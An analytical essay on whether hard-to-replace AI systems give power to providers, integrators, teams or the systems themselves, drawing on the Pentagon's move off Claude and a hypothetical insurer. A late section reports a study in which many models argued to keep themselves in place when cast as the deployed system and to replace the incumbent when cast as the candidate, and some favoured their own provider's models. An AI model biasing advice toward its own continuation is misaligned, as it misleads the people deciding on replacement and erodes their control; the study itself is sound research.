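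Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American. Parts of the military also acted quickly. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March a Marine colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. This is evidence of a decision, but not of what the marines used instead or how well it worked.

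In the spring the department signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. One aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock", according to the official statement quoted in OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*. Only three of the companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), offered models that the department is known to have tested as replacements for Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the cloud computing that such models run on. Nvidia offered its open models, and Reflection AI had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

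The department had rejected Claude because of its terms of use, so a substitute with the same terms would not have solved the problem. Yet OpenAI's amended contract bars domestic surveillance, and TechSpot reports that several of the eight companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The new suppliers may have accepted wording that left the final decision to the department. Even so, their terms differed less from Anthropic's than one would expect from the dispute.

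By early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It also ran a trial with 25 heavy users. People who use a model all day are likely to notice its faults, but 25 is a small sample. If each user chose between two models, at least 18 would have to choose the same one for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

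Unclassified systems have a separate portal, GenAI.mil, where staff already had Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August. Tucker (2026) adds in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing. It needed these checks even though the product was well known, OpenAI was already under contract, and the work was unclassified.

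### From 90 percent to "ceased"

On 10 September, eight days after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir finished by about 10 July, about four months after the order. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not report what the 90 percent was a share of. If Michael was counting systems, the remaining tenth could include the most difficult ones.

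By then the department had set itself a new deadline of 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven the week before.

If the BBC's sources were right, Michael's claim about Maven in September was wrong or incomplete. Palantir might have moved the main workload by July and left Claude in some lesser workflows, which would make both accounts partly true. Such remnants are easy to overlook, as Snyk's count of companies' AI components suggests. Alternatively, Michael may have exaggerated, since he had a stake in a quick success. The public evidence cannot settle this, but it supports the narrower conclusion that the department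 had moved most of its classified work within about six months and needed at least another month for the rest.

Michael gave a more qualified answer in November, when a CNBC interviewer asked whether the department was using Claude at all: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source, reports the exchange. His answer leaves room for other uses, one of which may be cybersecurity. In May he had said that Anthropic's Mythos model had capabilities "particular to finding cyber vulnerabilities and patching them", and OpIndia mentions reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was exploring its use. The department may have found Claude replaceable for reading intelligence reports but still wanted Anthropic's best model for finding software flaws.

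### Models, people and habits

The case counts against the strongest claims that one deployed model cannot be substituted for another. The department moved an embedded system to other suppliers during a war, and much of the move took less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders gave for certification. His figure may still be right for an ordinary replacement. This one had the defence secretary's backing, which can shorten the wait for certification, and changing the model inside Maven may need less checking than a new system would.

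The department also had advantages that most organizations lack. Three rival providers were already under contract and wanted the work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude, and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That is about as much warning as OpenAI gives before it retires a generally available model. The case therefore does not show what would have happened if Claude had stopped on 27 February.

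Seven months is not a reliable estimate for an insurer. An insurer would save time by not having to certify a model for secret networks, but it would be unlikely to have eight suppliers competing for its business. Michael's criticism of the department applies more widely. He called it a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model", and pointed out that this model might have fallen behind its competitors.

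The case is much weaker evidence about whether people can replace a model. Some of the old skills survived, since analysts could still query a dataset in Excel. But the department had used Claude for less than two years, and many of its staff had learned the work without it. Nobody reported a unit doing all of Claude's work by hand. At the pace Montgomery described, human analysts would have needed far more time or colleagues. The spreadsheets were a stopgap for some tasks until another model arrived.

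Retraining users was a separate problem from replacing the software. One contractor told Reuters that the department's IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". He also complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Six months later Michael reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. The users may have got used to the new models, or the models may have improved. They were probably also comparing the latest ChatGPT with a Claude model that was by then at least six months old.

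Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference mainly to restrictions on GenAI.mil. He could not build agents there, connect other software to the models or use them in his inbox, and a better model would not have removed those restrictions. OpIndia reports that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform, so his experience may not have been typical.

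The department has not published any measure of performance from before and after the change, such as the share of important reports that analysts missed or the time they needed to assess a target. Without one, we know from "transitioned" only that a different model is doing the work. It is still unclear whether the new models do it as well as Claude did, and so whether they are full substitutes.

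### The courts and a possible return

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She also ruled that the designation was invalid under one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

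The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two to one. The second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain functions, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. The rulings can stand together, but the second is enough to keep Claude out of defence work, because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

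On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

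Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the department to buy Claude again, since Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. The staff who delayed in March hoped Claude would return quickly. But by November, developers had built new workflows around other models and analysts had learned to use them, so going back to Claude would mean repeating much of the work of switching.

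## Whether non-substitutability gives power, and to whom

Claude was the only model on the Defense Department's classified networks, and the department needed more than six months to replace it. Anthropic still could not get the department to accept two restrictions on its use. A supplier can therefore be hard to replace and fail to get its way. The argument that non-substitutability gives somebody power over an organization has four premises and a conclusion:

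1. Whoever copes with uncertainty for others, is central to their work and is hard to replace controls strategic contingencies.
2. Control of strategic contingencies is power.
3. Some deployed AI systems cope with uncertainty and are central.
4. Lock-in and lost expertise make these systems hard to replace.
5. These systems, or those who control them, therefore have power over the organization.

The "or" in the conclusion leaves open who gets the power, which is much of the difficulty. In a department of people, those who do the work can also slow it down or refuse to do it. At the insurer, the model does the work, the provider can cut off access to it, and the claims staff control the prompts. The theory may correctly predict that the claims system creates power without predicting which of these parties gets it.

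### How much uncertainty the system absorbs

Some AI systems are clearly central, such as the insurer's claims system and, for some users, Claude in the Defense Department's Maven platform. Others, such as the insurer's tool for summarizing phone calls, could be off for a week without much harm.

It is less clear that the systems cope with uncertainty. When a storm brings in four thousand claims, the claims system settles the many that resemble earlier ones and passes the unusual ones to the twelve remaining handlers. The handlers deal with what is still unpredictable, much as the mechanics did in Crozier's tobacco plants, so if the theory is right, they should have some of the power.

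A new system also creates uncertainty. In Lucas's example, the budget manager faced it once she had to rely on the computing department. The insurer faces it too whenever its provider changes the model, and it relies on the people who test the new version. The premise holds for some systems, but the people around a system do part of the coping with uncertainty.

### Refusing work and setting terms

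The insurer's sixty handlers could once have refused overtime after a storm until the company raised their pay. The provider of its claims system can threaten to end the contract unless the insurer accepts a new price. The system itself does not withhold work to win concessions. Models do decline some requests, but their training largely determines which ones.

Emerson measured power by the resistance that one party can overcome in another, which seems to require that the first party can demand something. Suppose a town depends on its only bridge. The bridge's owner has power over the town because they can close the bridge or charge a toll. If nobody could close it, the town would depend on it just as much, but nobody would gain power from that dependence.

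If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody can cut off its access, since the model's maker cannot take back the copy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which classifies relations between organizations in the AI industry, similarly distinguishes the deliberate supply of a model or service from "one-sided dependency", in which one organization builds on another's product unilaterally. A deliberate supplier can usually stop supplying, while the maker of a published model may not even know who depends on it.

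Strategic contingencies theory requires less for power. For Hickson and colleagues, a unit has power if it determines another unit's behaviour, even without any demand or refusal. Their definition covers only social units, so it excludes a storm, which also determines what the handlers do that weekend but which few people would say has power over them. For the same reason, under this definition the claims department, including its software, has power, but the software alone does not.

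Others hold that power needs an agent with intentions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency requires one's own intention, an understanding of the situation, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside, so on this view they have no agency, and describing them as agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and use them. The warning about responsibility is sensible, but requiring intention is too strict a test of power, because departments often shape one another's work without anyone intending it. For example, a purchasing office that is always three weeks late forces other departments to plan around it.

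In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar takes a position between these two. He holds that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. On his view, a program that applies fixed rules is a tool of the people who installed it. But a system may itself hold power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users, and adds that this does not make them conscious or morally responsible.

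The claims system partly meets Lazar's conditions. On its busiest days it decides 1,200 claims and the handlers could check at most 240 of them, so at least four fifths of its decisions would take effect without review. A homeowner whose claim it wrongly rejects is affected by a decision that nobody effectively controlled. But the head of claims can lower the system's payment limit, rewrite its prompt or, at a high cost, switch it off. The system may therefore have power over the homeowner but not much over the insurer.

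Whether this counts as power is partly a matter of definition. The ability to withhold work or set terms matters in practice because without it nobody can use the insurer's dependence to obtain anything. A system that does neither can still change what the insurer does, for better or worse, but it makes no demand for the insurer to resist.

### Which substitute is missing

Lock-in and lost expertise remove different substitutes for a system, so they benefit different parties. The premise that both make a system hard to replace doesn't distinguish between these effects.

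| Would another provider's model do? | Would people do? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The provider, but only by as much as the cost of moving allows |
| No | Yes | The provider, until people become the cheaper choice |
| Yes | No | No single provider gains much, although the insurer cannot do without AI |
| No | No | The provider, by a wide margin |

The provider can raise its price much further when no other model can do the work. With equally good rivals, the insurer's switching cost let the provider charge up to 200,000 euros a year more than those rivals. If no other model would do but the insurer could restore its old department, it would have to hire 48 handlers at 60,000 euros each. Their salaries would total 2.88 million euros a year, compared with 1 million for the model. The provider could then raise its price by up to 1.88 million euros a year, or somewhat more because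 the insurer would also have to recruit and train the handlers. If people could not do the work either, the only limit on the price would be what the insurer's business is worth.

If the insurer can replace its model with another provider's but not with people, it can make providers compete for its business, but it still needs at least one of them to operate. Providers as a group could exploit this by raising their prices together. There is no sign that they have, and doing so is harder because the leading provider changes often. A legal ban on automated decisions would hurt the insurer badly, but it would not give any provider more power.

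Lost expertise can also help a provider indirectly. An insurer that can no longer judge estimates may be afraid to use a rival provider's model, and its current provider then gains almost as much as if the rival did not exist.

A provider's power also depends on how quickly it can stop the service. The insurer can tolerate a gap of five working days but needs fifty to install another provider's model. A provider that could stop tomorrow would therefore have a great deal of power for about ten weeks, even in a market full of good rivals. Six months' notice would remove most of this power. This helps explain why Anthropic got so little from its position in the Defense Department. The company offered to help with the move instead of threatening to cut off access, and the department planned on six months of continued use. We do not know what the department would have conceded to a supplier that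 was prepared to stop at once.

### Written prompts and unwritten habits

Routinizing the claims handlers' work has already made them easier to replace. Their past decisions became the examples and test cases for the claims system, and forty of the sixty handlers then left.

The same process can weaken whoever runs the system now. If the insurer has a written record of its prompts, its payment rules and two thousand test claims with correct outcomes, a new team or supplier can start from it. The record is more useful if its instructions describe the results the insurer wants. "The estimate should cover three weeks of drying for a flooded cellar" is useful to any model or person, while "Estimate generously for drying" corrects one model's habit and may mislead the next model.

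Undocumented adaptation makes the system harder to replace and benefits whoever holds it. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on the provider's machines, the insurer loses the result when it leaves, so the provider benefits, even though the provider cannot read what the model has learned either. An outside software firm benefits if it has set up the links to the payment system and keeps the details to itself, and an employee benefits if only they know that the system always misjudges slate roofs.

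The people who could write these things down often have a reason not to, since missing records helped protect both the tobacco mechanics and the computing staff whom Lucas described. They may also leave things out unintentionally, because writing documentation is dull and other work is usually more urgent. A manager can check the quality of the records by asking someone outside the team to run the tests using only the written instructions.

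The theory also predicts that a unit gains power by imposing routines on others. The repair firms now describe damage in the categories the claims system accepts, and the telephone staff follow its notes. Whoever defines those categories has some control over the work of both groups.

### Provider, integrator, team and managers

The provider can most clearly withhold work, and it usually depends much less on the customer than the customer depends on it. Suppose the insurer is one of 2,000 customers that each pay the provider the same amount. The provider would lose only 0.05 percent of its revenue if the insurer left, while the insurer would lose the means to settle 960 of its 1,200 daily claims, or 80 percent, if the provider withdrew its service.

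Hopkins and colleagues observe that large enterprise users can notably influence the providers of models and computing infrastructure, whereas individual consumers usually shape the industry only in aggregate. They give no figures, and it is unclear how large a customer has to be to have this influence. A government department might matter to a provider for more than what it pays, because other buyers take its choice as a recommendation.

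Interviews suggest that many customers feel the imbalance. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), nine interviewees from organizations that serve a social mission reported considerable dependence on outside AI companies and worried about lock-in, data ownership and geopolitical restrictions. They thought that purchasing centered on a few vendors and often overlooked their organizations' real needs. High prices also pushed some organizations towards consumer tools over which they had little control. These interviews are good evidence that the customers feel dependent but weaker evidence that vendors have power over them, because people can feel dependent on a supplier that never demands anything of them.

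An integrator, a company that fits a model into a customer's work, may be harder to remove than the model's provider. Palantir integrated Claude into Maven. When the Defense Department banned Claude, Palantir had to change the model and rebuild parts of its software, but Maven stayed. An integrator can therefore keep its place when the provider loses its own. The department never tried to remove Palantir, however, so we cannot tell from this case how hard that would have been.

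Customers can avoid an integrator by building the application themselves. Klotz thinks the risk of lock-in moderately favours this, as long as the firm actively manages its remaining dependence on AI providers. Building in-house also moves power within the firm, because employees then know what the integrator used to know.

Lucas argued that each new computer application transfers power to the computing department, the internal team that runs the system, unless the firm takes special steps to prevent it. His survey casts doubt on this, since managers ranked that department last for power. But he also found that managers who had been more involved in designing applications rated the department's influence lower. He suggests that their involvement let them keep some of the control that users otherwise hand over. Causation could also run the other way, if managers get involved only where the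 computing staff are too weak to keep them out.

Poor documentation protected computing departments only temporarily. Lucas mentions firms that drastically changed their computing staff over several years by hiring new managers, and he saw the spread of small local computers partly as users' attempt to regain control. Given enough time, the insurer could likewise retrain or replace its AI team. Until then, the team can influence which model the insurer buys, because it chooses the test cases and explains the results.

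An AI team may still become more powerful than the computing departments of the early 1980s, because settling claims is an insurer's main business, whereas processing transactions was a background task in a container factory. The team's place in the organization could matter too. Schmitt (2025), in *Organizing at the Artificial Intelligence Frontier*, compared organizations that had introduced AI in their customer service centres and found three ways of organizing the work, labelled the AI business unit, the AI team and the AI stream. The study uses resource dependence theory, which starts from an organization's need for resources that others control, and explains these structures as responses to needs that are hard to predict. It covers how resources are allocated but not how much power the resulting units have. Strategic contingencies theory would predict more power for a unit on which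 many departments depend than for one that serves a single department, but this prediction would need to be tested.

The managers who chose the system have a different kind of power. They decide what work it does, what counts as an acceptable result and who gets to test the alternatives. Clegg objected that strategic contingencies theory takes such decisions for granted. Managers can also use the system to win arguments. If the claims department wants to pay quickly and the finance department wants to pay less, the manager who writes the prompt can settle the dispute while appearing to make a technical choice.

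That advantage may not last. The head of claims still has the authority to switch off the system and overrule its estimates, but she mostly sees what the system passes on to her staff. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager signs off on every decision.

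### The system as a candidate

Some scholars argue that the system itself also holds power. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" and propose treating them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This describes what the systems do, such as making consequential decisions and coordinating activity on a large scale, and does not imply that they are persons. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing by algorithm, also holds that some algorithmic systems exercise power themselves, but adds that existing ones are always also tools that some people use to exercise power over others.

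These arguments mainly concern power over the public. A system would have power over the organization that runs it only if its behaviour affected what the organization could do about the system. Its advice, for example, could have this effect. If the insurer asks its claims model whether to install a successor, a biased answer could help keep the model in place.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for this bias. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organization compares a deployed model with a candidate replacement. Each scenario listed both models' scores on three to five standard tests, and the candidate's average was up to five percentage points higher. Each tested model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed model and once as the candidate. The scores were identical both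 times, so a consistent judge would give the same answer in both roles.

The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when the model itself was that system, but recommended replacing it when the model was the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. The biased models cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the deployed model, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate. These reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two points better.

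One version of the model Qwen3-30B reversed itself in 76.6 percent of scenarios. This rate fell to about 68 percent when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model, and to 32 percent when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. Models that reasoned at length before answering were usually more consistent. In another test, the deployed system was a known security risk. The six models tested still reversed themselves in 31 to 78 percent of scenarios, though three of them did so less often than in the main test.

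Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders with no role. These neutral verdicts generally agreed with the candidate's. For the models with the highest rates, the neutral verdicts agreed weakly or not at all with the deployed model's, which suggests that most of the inconsistency came from resistance to replacement. But when the performance gap was small, the neutral verdicts of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mostly agreed with the deployed system's. Keeping an old system is often sensible if the gain is only one point, so some of the reversals may have come from the candidate favoring replacement too readily.

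The study does not claim or show that models want to survive. A model may only be arguing for the side its role suggests, as a student does in a debate. The scenarios are also artificial, and some of the models that reasoned at length may have recognized that they were being tested.

The bias matters to the insurer, whatever its cause, if somebody acts on the advice. It could also benefit the provider more than the model. In a test with published scores and the models' real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Google's own Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent. An insurer that followed such advice would tend to stay with the same provider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred the other way, accepting almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its consistency in the main test may partly be deference. The insurer can avoid both problems by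 comparing the models on its own insurance claims and having people read the results.

### Price, timing, permitted uses and decisions

A party that controls a hard-to-replace system could use its position to raise the price, choose when the customer must make changes, restrict what the customer may do, or influence the customer's decisions. Some of these effects are much better supported by evidence than others.

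The evidence that non-substitutability gives providers power is weakest for price. Published prices have mostly fallen, and no study shows a provider charging more to customers who cannot easily switch. Interviewees in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* complained that the best systems were unaffordable, but that can happen without lock-in.

The strongest evidence of providers' power over customers concerns timing. Providers regularly set the dates by which customers have to leave a model, and most customers comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given less notice than they had promised. This power affects any customer who needs more time to replace a model than the provider allows, even if the customer is not locked in to the provider.

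Providers also decide which uses to permit, though customers with good substitutes can reject the terms. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Defense Department as a customer. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, which could cope because it already offered other companies' models. A customer without substitutes would have had to comply or stop work.

The best evidence on the organization's decisions is experimental. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, notes that providers train their models to fit certain values, such as safety and honesty, before selling them. Customers can change the prompts and the workflow but not this training. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one of which fitted the provider's values better. In one dilemma, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising,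 and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source.

Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. A reversal means that a model favoured the option closer to the provider's values without pressure but chose the other option in most of its answers under pressure.

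| Model | Favoured the provider's values without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 10 of 20 dilemmas | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after this training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two versions of Llama share a design, so their training is the likely cause of the difference between them. Part of the effect comes from how firmly a model prefers one option to begin with. If it chooses that option with probability *p*, then the smallest change that would bring it to even odds, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, is

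−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*))

This is 0.51 for *p* = 0.90 and 1.61 for *p* = 0.99, so a model at 0.99 has about three times as far to move as one at 0.90. The results for the trained Llama fit this. At least one kind of pressure reversed its choice in two of the four dilemmas where its preference was weakest, and in none of the nine where its preference was strongest.

Training also changed which group Llama put first when it ranked five groups affected by a business decision. Shareholders came first in 69 percent of cases before the training and 28 percent afterwards, while customers rose from 8 to 42 percent. The model was about as far from treating the five groups equally after the training as before, so an organization that adopts either version also takes on a set of priorities.

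The experiments don't fully support Park's conclusion that better prompts cannot solve this problem. The pressure consisted of short descriptions of the company's situation, and the prompts were deliberately simple. A model that recommends caution when a company is short of money might still follow an explicit rule about when to stop production. The untrained Llama also had only a slight preference in many of the dilemmas, so a little pressure was enough to reverse it. The experiments measured recommendations, which managers can reject. The results are good evidence that providers set the defaults, but weaker evidence that customers cannot change them.

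Changing providers may not remove these defaults either. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the option closer to the provider's values every time they answered without pressure. An insurer that switched from one to the other would have received the same initial recommendations, though it would have found the new model easier or harder to sway. Several providers can therefore influence a customer's decisions in the same direction, even if the customer could replace any one of them.

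Park suggests that this influence could grow. Organizations may prefer to hand over decisions that cause internal conflict, because following a model's recommendation lets them avoid the argument. They would then get less practice at settling such conflicts themselves, and depend more on the provider's values. Nobody has tested this yet. If it happened at the insurer, the provider would shape how claims and finance resolve their disputes, probably without knowing the disputes existed.
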